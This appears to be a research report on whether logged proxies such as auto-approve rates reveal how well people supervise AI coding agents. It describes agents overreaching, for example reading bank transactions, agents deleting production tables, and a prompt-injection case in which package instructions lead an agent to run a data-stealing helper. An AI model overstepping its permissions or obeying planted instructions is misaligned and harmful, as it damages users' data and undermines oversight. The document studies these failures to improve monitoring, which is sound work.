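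The Munich study measured behaviour several years after the crashes, so its results cannot show whether the drivers who relaxed most also crashed most. To validate a proxy, a study of agents should record supervision and harm in the same sessions.

### HIV prevention pills

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication taken to prevent HIV infection. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study, puts its effectiveness above 99%. In Madrid, *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users for two years, with check-ups every three months. Condom use fell, while recreational drug use and the number of sexual partners stayed the same. Rates of other sexually transmitted infections, particularly gonorrhoea and chlamydia, were very high.

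The fall in condom use does not imply that these people's risk of HIV had risen. With a direct cut of 99%, their exposure would have to increase 100-fold to cancel the benefit. If it tripled, their risk would still be 97% lower than before, because 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. People who miss doses have less protection, but even with a direct cut of 90%, tripled exposure would leave their risk 70% lower.

The pills do not prevent gonorrhoea, so less condom use raises the risk of gonorrhoea with no direct protection to offset it. The same change in behaviour can therefore accompany a large fall in one harm and a rise in another. With agents, a classifier might block destructive commands but miss subtle errors in code. If users stop reading the agent's work because they trust the classifier, fewer databases may be lost while more faulty code reaches customers. A study needs to estimate the effect on each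 kind of harm separately.

The Madrid study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that PrEP caused the fall in condom use. Frequent check-ups also find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* notes that sex without condoms had been increasing among American men who have sex with men since the early 2000s, before PrEP existed. The Danish study likewise reports that it is unclear whether PrEP or something else explains the changes seen while PrEP was being introduced.

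*Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* cites a French survey in which up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. But none of the PrEP trials up to that point had found riskier behaviour. Those trials used placebos, so participants did not know whether they were protected and had less reason to take extra risks. Placebo trials measure a safeguard's direct effect well, but they can miss much of the risk compensation.

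### Predicting harm from several proxies

Online companies have developed tools for a similar problem, because they often want to know a product change's effect on revenue or customer loyalty before those outcomes are available. Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. For agents, it would work like this:

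1. Take older data that include both behaviour and harm, and fit a model that predicts severe harm from auto-approve, credentials and other measures.
2. Use the model to predict harm for every session in a new experiment, in which some users have the safeguard and others don't.
3. Subtract the average prediction in one group from the average in the other.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. The two groups in the experiment must be comparable, as they are after random assignment. The measures must satisfy Prentice's second criterion once the model accounts for users' earlier characteristics. And the relationship between the measures and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

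The last two assumptions fail if the old data come from before the safeguard and the index contains only behaviour. In the example where auto-approve doubles and the safeguard directly halves harm, the index would predict a 29% increase in harm, although harm would fall by 36%. Adding a measure of how many dangerous actions ran would help, because much of the safeguard's direct effect comes from changing that number. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation* says that including more short-term outcomes makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but that common causes can still bias the result.

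The method can work well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with the revenue a company had earned after 18 months. After the first month, the two estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) applied the method to randomised experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more and shorter tests outweighs the loss in reliability.

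These companies could check their predictions by waiting for the outcomes. Severe harm from AI agents is rare rather than delayed, so following the same sessions for longer would reveal few additional incidents.

### Checking a proxy across past experiments

Some companies use a simpler method, described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), that multiplies a short-term effect by a conversion factor. To convert a change in auto-approve into a change in harm, a company would need past experiments that measured both. It could plot each experiment as a point, with the effect on auto-approve on one axis and the effect on harm on the other. A strong relationship between the two effects is called a trial-level association. It is better evidence than a correlation between sessions because random assignment produced each effect.

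Chance can recreate the session-level correlation in such a plot. If one group in an experiment happens to include more risk-takers, it will tend to have both more auto-approve and more harm, even if the safeguard does nothing. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the size of the problem. The covariance is a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and on average:

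Covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/*n*) × covariance between individuals

Here *n* is the number of people in each experiment. Running more experiments of the same size does not remove the extra term, so Bibaut and colleagues propose corrections. One compares each person's data with an effect estimated from everyone else in the same experiment, so chance variation in one person cannot affect both sides of the comparison. Netflix has used their methods to build proxies.

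The corrections do not solve the problem of direct effects. Bibaut and colleagues show that if the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy, the slope of the plot still measures the part of the effect that passes through the proxy. Risk compensation makes this condition unlikely to hold, because people have more reason to relax when a safeguard protects them better. The table gives an invented example of a company with three past safeguards and a new one that only looks protective.

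| Safeguard | Direct cut in harm | Exposed actions | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, weak | 20% | 1.1 times | 0.88 |
| Past, moderate | 40% | 1.25 times | 0.75 |
| Past, strong | 60% | 1.5 times | 0.60 |
| New, ineffective | None | 1.5 times | 1.50 |

In the three past cases, harm fell most where exposure rose most. A company that relied on this pattern would see a 50% rise in exposure under the new safeguard and predict 40% less harm, but harm would rise by 50%. The trial-level association was perfectly consistent, but it depended on users judging the safeguards correctly.

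Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, address the choice between proxies. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the outcome:

Quality = *r* / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here *r* is the correlation across experiments between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the outcome. The noise is the sampling variance of the estimated effect on the proxy in the new experiment, and the signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. Larger experiments have less noise, so the best proxy depends on the sample size. This illustration uses invented inputs.

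| Proxy | *r* | Noise/signal in a small experiment | Quality | Quality with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Auto-approve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Auto-approve is the better proxy in the small experiment because it is much less noisy. With ten times the data, irreversible actions become the better proxy because they track harm more closely.

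Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system. The method assumes that the true effects in past and new experiments come from the same distribution, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. The assumption was plausible for the recommendation system, where they found no significant evidence against it. It would be much less plausible for a vendor that had tested only changes to prompts and was now introducing classifier review.

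Newer methods relax some of these requirements. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* handles unmeasured common causes of the proxy and the outcome. *A Distributionally Robust Framework* checks whether a proxy stays aligned with the outcome across a range of plausible populations. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) combines a proxy with direct measurements of the outcome, and gives the proxy more weight when past experiments show that the true effects on the two are correlated. This suits studies of AI agents because it still uses the few recorded incidents. But choosing the proxy's weight again requires past experiments that measured the outcome.

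### Validating a proxy takes the missing harm data

Validating a proxy for severe harm takes a very large amount of data. Suppose a vendor tests many safeguards, each with a million sessions per group. At the session study's base rate, each group would have about 535 severe incidents. The standard error of the log rate ratio, which measures how much it varies by chance, would be √(1/535 + 1/535) = 0.061.

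Suppose the true log rate ratios vary between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical safeguard changes severe harm by about 5% more or less than average. The variance of the true effects is 0.05² = 0.0025, and chance adds 0.061² = 0.0037. Differences in the true effects therefore account for 0.0025/0.0062, or about 40%, of the observed variance.

Even a proxy that tracked the true effects on harm perfectly and had no noise of its own would therefore have an expected correlation of only √0.40, or 0.63, with the observed effects. The table shows how this correlation depends on the size of the experiments.

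| Sessions per group in each rollout | Expected incidents per group | Standard error | Share of variation that is real | Correlation with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 53 | 0.19 | 6% | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 535 | 0.06 | 40% | 0.63 |
| 10 million | 5,347 | 0.02 | 87% | 0.93 |

If harm were 100 times rarer, less than 1% of the variation would be real with a million sessions per group.

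The vendor would need about 17 rollouts, or 34 million sessions in total, to have 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.63, according to a standard formula for correlations. If the proxy's true correlation with the effects on harm were 0.5 instead of 1, the observed correlation would be about 0.32, and the vendor would need about 76 rollouts, or 152 million sessions. By comparison, detecting a 10% rise in severe harm directly takes 6.2 million sessions across both groups.

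Statistical corrections can estimate how much of the variation is noise, but they can't recover the true effect of each safeguard. If one rollout has an observed log rate ratio 0.08 above the average, the best guess is that its true value is 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 above the average, with large remaining uncertainty.

Validation is easier if safeguards differ more in their effects. If the standard deviation of their effects were 0.2 instead of 0.05, about 91% of the observed variation would be real at a million sessions per group. But the vendor would have to count incidents to learn that the effects varied this much. *Novel Criteria* gives criteria for excluding the surrogate paradox that have a similar limitation, since they can be tested with observed data only if the data include the outcome.

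A vendor with 34 million sessions and reliable incident counts would already have direct estimates for its 17 safeguards. The validated proxy would reduce the data needed only for later safeguards, and only if users responded to those as they had to the first 17.

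## Do approvals and other signs of oversight predict whether dangerous actions are caught?

Rejecting more approval prompts prevents harm only if the rejected prompts include the dangerous ones. Researchers can check this by showing reviewers harmless imitations of dangerous actions and recording how often the reviewers stop them. Because the researchers choose how often the imitations appear, they can estimate a catch rate from hundreds of people instead of millions of sessions.

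### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published a planted test in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

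The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The Wilson intervals are about 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for the classifier, so chance can't explain the gap. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

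| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would have been a poor backup for the classifier. Testers caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were apparently harder for people too. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

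Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people rather than from the same people as they tired. Unless Anthropic chose at random when the planted command appeared, the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers at each stage, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval for the fall.

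### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed it was disposable. A developer whose own production database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should both have raised the catch rate. We can't tell which effect was larger. To match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

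Anthropic was also defending a product decision. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped, which matters because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. It also doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 1,053 results would largely repeat the same judgements, and the interval around its catch rate would be too narrow. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

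Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer making one such change may well be more careful than a tester answering their fiftieth prompt, but Anthropic did not test this.

The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it. In one attack he describes, a software package contains instructions for the agent to download model files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals data. Willison is not sure how any version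 of auto mode could prevent this, and wants to find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Overreach during a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports an experiment that no vendor sponsored. Yan preregistered it, recording the planned analysis before collecting the data. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day, in which it handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were required for the user's tasks and 7 overreached, for example by reading the user's bank transactions.

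One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let 8 of the required actions run and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreaches, to the participant. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | People | Overreaching prompts approved | All overreaching actions blocked |
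|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Model chose what to ask | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3 to 26), but that difference was no longer significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Excluding them increased the gap between rule-writers and people who decided on every action to 25 points.

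The rules settled few decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. That rate exaggerates how permissive they were, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action no longer saw prompts about it. Of all the overreaching actions, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Saved rules in a coding agent can distort its approval rate in the same way, by changing which prompts the user sees.

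In the model-review group, detecting a risky action often did not stop it. The model sent all 7 overreaches to the participants, who let 46% of them through. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. The rule-writers blocked less than the others, but their reported sense of control did not reliably differ.

Overreach is milder than severe harm, and participants may have welcomed some of it. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, this group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. The action closest to severe harm was permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 35% approved. The study took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk.

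### Better information on the approval screen

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen itself matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the final request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

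The 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. Twenty volunteers used each screen and made 120 decisions about unsafe requests and 120 about legitimate ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
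| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Hossain and colleagues focused on the last two screens, which contain identical facts. They estimated that organising the facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Legitimate approvals fell by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. Both intervals include zero, and the team did not preregister the analysis.

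The evidence that more information helps is stronger. Unsafe approvals were 31 points lower with the best screen than with the short description. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between two decisions by the same person, a rough 95% interval for this difference is 14 to 47 points.

Reviewers with the best screen also rejected more legitimate requests, which would matter much more if unsafe requests were rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, then at the rates in the table, reviewers with the best screen would catch about three more of them than reviewers with the short description, but would also reject about 580 more legitimate requests. Many users would probably turn the prompts off before they reached the first unsafe request.

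### Why do catch rates differ so much?

People caught 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, 60% of the overreaching actions when Yan asked them about every action, and 45% to 76% of the unsafe requests on the four approval screens. Anthropic describes the commands in its test as clearly dangerous, so difficulty in judging them is unlikely to be the main reason that its rate was the lowest.

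The rarity of dangerous requests is a more plausible explanation. Half of the requests in the approval-screen experiment were unsafe, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreaches. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 routine prompts. People who often see bad requests have a reason to watch for more, and they may also reject more harmless ones. Even with the short description, participants rejected 8% of legitimate requests, while Claude Code users reject only 3% of all prompts. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare.

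Another difference is that the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they did coding work, whereas participants in the other two experiments only had to decide what to allow.

Oversight also depends on what the prompt shows, and ordinary prompts show little. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, which counts this among the least informative designs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists uninformative prompts as a contributing factor in 31 of its 290 reports of file damage. One prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader could not tell from that line whether the script was dangerous.

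Deliberate deception makes the judgement even harder. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports an experiment with 303 people, many of whom were susceptible to deception through compromised agents.

The experiments differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable. More information raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. In Yan's study, the rate among people who decided on every action ranged from 12% for the airport call to 79% for the public post. Anthropic's conditions are the closest match for a developer who answers dozens of one-line prompts during other work. That developer's catch rate is probably nearer to 14% than to 60%, though real stakes could raise it.

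### Defects that pass the tests

People also oversee agents by checking finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

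Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look for mistakes. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised it. A log that only counted these checks would show oversight in 92% of the tasks, more than twice the share in which participants fixed the defect.

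Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They were not typing for 62% of the time in successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish successes from misses. Some eye movements differed overall, but the pattern disappeared or reversed in comparisons of each person's successes with their own misses. Heart and breathing measures showed no reliable difference.

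The extra time may partly be a result of finding the defect, because the person then has to fix it and test the code again. The averages do not separate the time before the discovery from the time after it. The pauses are also hard to interpret, because people stop typing while they wait for the agent to rewrite the code. Tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The defects were small planted bugs, and a reviewer who is good at finding bugs may still miss a dangerous command.

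People who oversee agents outside programming make similar mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants supervised an agent that operates a computer. On one of the three tasks, 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. Only two participants noticed that the agent had made a false assumption about where the user lived. Many reviewed only the final result unless something in it looked unlikely.

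### What practitioners report about their own reviewing

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

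About 77% of the practitioners also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. If they do, they could approve nearly every request and still catch most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers showed little sign of this selective care, since they approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than working practitioners, or practitioners may overestimate their own care. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it relies on self-reports.

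Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often.

### Which logged signs carry information?

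The overall approval rate contains almost no information about the catch rate, because so few prompts are dangerous. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are dangerous and users reject 3% of the harmless ones. If users catch 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, the approval rate is 96.99%. If they catch 89%, it is 96.91%. A change in how often users reject harmless prompts could easily hide that difference. The approval rate for risky commands alone, such as deletions, should be more informative, but none of these experiments tested it as a predictor.

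A very high acceptance rate may still be a sign that someone isn't paying attention. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied students using a code completion tool that sometimes tested their attention. Students who accepted more of its suggestions did worse on these tests, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better.

Decision time is therefore a promising sign, and a vendor can calculate it if its logs record when each prompt appeared. But it is comparable only between similar commands on the same screen. In the approval-screen experiment, participants decided faster and approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen organised the facts around the consequence, so it would have been wrong to treat their speed as carelessness. The number of prompts a user has already answered in a session also seems informative, though the evidence comes only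 from Anthropic's test. Counts of checks or keystrokes are poor evidence of whether the user looked in the right place, and users' confidence is no better.

A planted test measures the catch rate directly and needs little data. With one test per person, about 100 people per group are enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% with 80% power, and about 1,260 per group to detect a fall from 13.6% to 10%. Testing the same people often could make them more careful than usual. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This is weak evidence, because the 11 cases came from only six people.

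None of these experiments measured real harm. The planted commands never ran, the simulated actions touched no real accounts, and nobody used the faulty code. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of the agent's actions, with the loss of rows from a production database as an example of level 7 out of 10. The agent did something at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

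Those are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and users mostly chose their own mode. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them harmful. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harmful sessions are equally common in both modes.

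## How can a shift in a proxy mislead?

A proxy can change even though users supervise an agent just as they did before. It can also stay the same when they supervise it far less. Most of these failures leave signs an analyst can look for.

### A new default that removes prompts

In auto mode, classifier review replaces most permission prompts, so proxies based on prompts change as soon as a session uses it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and later on every plan. In an update dated 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. People who had chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Everyone else moved to auto mode without deciding to trust the agent more.

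The change affects several proxies at once. The table follows from Anthropic's description of auto mode in its documentation on permission modes.

| Proxy | What auto mode changes even if users stay the same |
|---|---|
| Auto-approve share | Jumps if analysts count auto mode as auto-approve |
| Prompts per session | Fall, because the classifier reviews the actions instead |
| New standing rules | Probably fall, because users create many of them by clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt |
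| Approval rate | Covers a smaller and probably riskier set of actions |
| Length of unattended work | Probably rises, because auto mode nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions |

The approval rate can even move in the wrong direction. Auto mode still prompts users for actions they have set to "ask", for a few special cases, and after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Suppose that before auto mode, users answered 1,000 prompts and rejected 30. Auto mode then takes over 950 of these decisions, and the remaining 50 prompts include 20 of the actions that users would reject. The approval rate falls from 97% to 60%. An analyst might conclude that users had become far more careful, even though they would have judged every action as before.

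Claude Code's logs only partly separate these cases. They record the source of each permission decision, but one value, "config", covers saved rules, the permission mode, inherently safe tools and permissions the user granted earlier in the session. Anthropic notes that the record doesn't show which of these applied. Versions before 2.1.216 also logged a failed permission prompt as a rejection by the user, while later versions log it as "config". If such failures were common at a company, updating the software would lower its recorded rejection rate.

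A better check is the record that Claude Code makes when the permission mode changes during a session. It gives the old mode, the new mode and usually the cause. A user who presses a keyboard shortcut to enter auto mode has chosen it, whereas a session that starts in auto mode should produce no such record. Some changes are still ambiguous. For example, one of the two usual ways to accept a plan from Claude also switches the session to auto mode, and the user may only have wanted the work to begin. Anthropic has also added the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to the records from Cowork, another of its agent products, which makes it easier to separate the model's decisions from the user's.

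Analysts should also look at behaviour that the default doesn't set, such as how often users give the agent production credentials. Enterprise customers got the new default later than individuals. If individuals gave the agent production credentials more often in the meantime but enterprise customers didn't, the classifier may have made people more willing to take risks. The comparison would be imperfect because companies and individuals differ in other ways.

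### Cursor's three percentages

Cursor, the coding agent involved in the PocketOS accident, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. They add that some enterprise customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

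The 40% and 4% figures can't be compared directly, so they don't show a fall. The 4% is a share of the actions the classifier reviewed, and most actions never reach it because a sandbox or a list of allowed commands already covers them. If the classifier reviewed 100 of every 1,000 actions and blocked 4, it would block 0.4% of all actions. The 40% comes from only some customers, under an earlier arrangement.

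The 7% is a share of chats, so it depends on how long the chats are. It also counts only interruptions, and many blocks don't interrupt the user because the agent first gets an explanation and can often try something else. If each chat had ten reviewed actions, and the classifier blocked each one with an independent probability of 4%, about 34% of chats would contain a block. If 7% of chats had an interruption, that would be only about one in five of the chats with a block.

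None of the three figures measures users' supervision or harm. A low block rate could mean that the agent rarely tries anything dangerous, or that the classifier misses most dangerous actions. Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled rows from internal sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases, but they don't report its catch rate. Auto-review is the default only for new users, and existing users have to turn it on, so comparing people with and without it would partly mean comparing new users with experienced ones.

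To show what changed, Cursor would need to publish counts of actions, reviews, blocks and interruptions for the same customers before and after they adopted Auto-review.

### Do interruptions replace approvals?

Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. That is an 80% increase in relative terms, though The Decoder describes it as slight. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring users to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

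Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. As an agent does more, its users get less practice at the task and know less about what is going on. They become passive observers, yet still have to step in at rare moments that demand skill and close knowledge of the situation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a user who interrupts often may still have lost track of what the agent is doing.

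Anthropic's data fit either view. None of the five most common reasons for interrupting was specifically to stop a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a good sign, as it does the rise in interruptions per turn. The two measures differ, but if a rise in one and a fall in the other are both good signs, neither change can show whether people are paying attention.

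Mitchell and colleagues' argument also has gaps. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It doesn't follow users of coding agents over time to see whether they get worse at catching dangerous actions.

Interruptions cannot replace approvals for every kind of action. An approval prompt holds a command back until the user answers, whereas a user has to interrupt a command before it finishes. The deletion at PocketOS took a single call and nine seconds, so even an attentive user would have had little chance to stop it. Watching works better against slow mistakes, such as a long task heading in the wrong direction.

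On the other hand, users may not have to interrupt many dangerous actions to be as well protected as they were by approval prompts. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands at the prompt. A user that inattentive could switch to auto-approve and be equally well protected by stopping about one dangerous action in seven before it did damage, but an engineer who used to catch 90% at the prompt would have to stop 90% of them.

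A planted test would do the most to settle the dispute. During auto-approved work, a vendor could show users a planted command and record whether they interrupt before it would have finished. The vendor should test the same users as they gain experience, on tasks of similar difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking review time and requests for more information. The table adds the kinds of action that users interrupt and shows what each view would predict.

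| Data | If users monitor actively | If users lose track |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test during auto-approved work | Experienced users stop the action at least as often as new users | Experienced users stop it less often |
| Interruptions by type of action | More frequent for risky actions | About as frequent for harmless actions |
| Time spent reviewing | Rises as the work gets more complex | Stays flat or falls |
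| Requests for more information | More frequent when the stakes are high | Equally rare whatever the stakes |

Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring how often users disagree with the agent. This rate is harder to interpret because it falls when the agent improves as well as when users become less careful. Planted errors help because the tester can keep their difficulty constant.

### A catch rate can collapse without moving the approval rate

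In the earlier example, 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 10%, users approve nine times as many dangerous actions, but the approval rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points.

If users reject 3% of harmless prompts, detecting that change with 80% power would take about 725,000 prompts per group, even if every prompt were independent. A large vendor has that many, but it couldn't tell whether the collapse had caused the change or users had started rejecting 2.92% of harmless prompts instead of 3%. The rejection rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code has fallen from 7% to 3%, which is 50 times the change that the collapse would cause.

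The approval rate may even make users look more careful. If they start rejecting 3.2% of harmless prompts, perhaps because they dislike the agent's coding style, the approval rate falls by 0.12 points even though the catch rate has collapsed.

The approval rate changes more when it covers only risky commands. If 1 in 20 deletion prompts is dangerous, the same collapse raises the approval rate for deletions by 4 points. In a planted test, ten people per group would be more than enough to detect the collapse.

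### Averages hide a few risky users

Risk can also rise among too few users to affect an average. Suppose 1,000 of a product's 100,000 sessions have access to production systems. Severe harm occurs in 200 per 10,000 of these sessions and in 2 per 10,000 of the others, so about 40 incidents are expected. If users then grant production access in another 2,000 sessions, the expected total roughly doubles, to about 79. The other 98% of sessions are unchanged, and the auto-approve share, the approval rate and the interruption rate could all stay the same.

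Anthropic's February study found a similar pattern in turn length. The 99.9th percentile almost doubled over a period of months, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable, so an analyst who followed only the median would have missed the change.

In the study, Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, and reported the mean for each cluster of similar actions. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, which could combine many trivial updates with a few that could take a business offline. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. The analysis also automatically leaves out clusters with too few tool calls or customers, so a dangerous practice limited to a handful of customers would not appear.

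Analysts can expose this problem by counting dangerous combinations directly. In the example above, the number of sessions with production access would have tripled. A vendor should also report how many of those sessions had no reviewer, and how many users they came from.

### Deleted tables that nobody needed

Some proxies signal danger when no harm has occurred. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who ran coding agents with approvals switched off, in development environments that held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents issued commands that deleted tables in production. A monitor that counts destructive commands would have recorded two alarming events. But in both cases, the developer had created the table shortly before as scratch space and meant to rebuild it. The team lost no production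 data.

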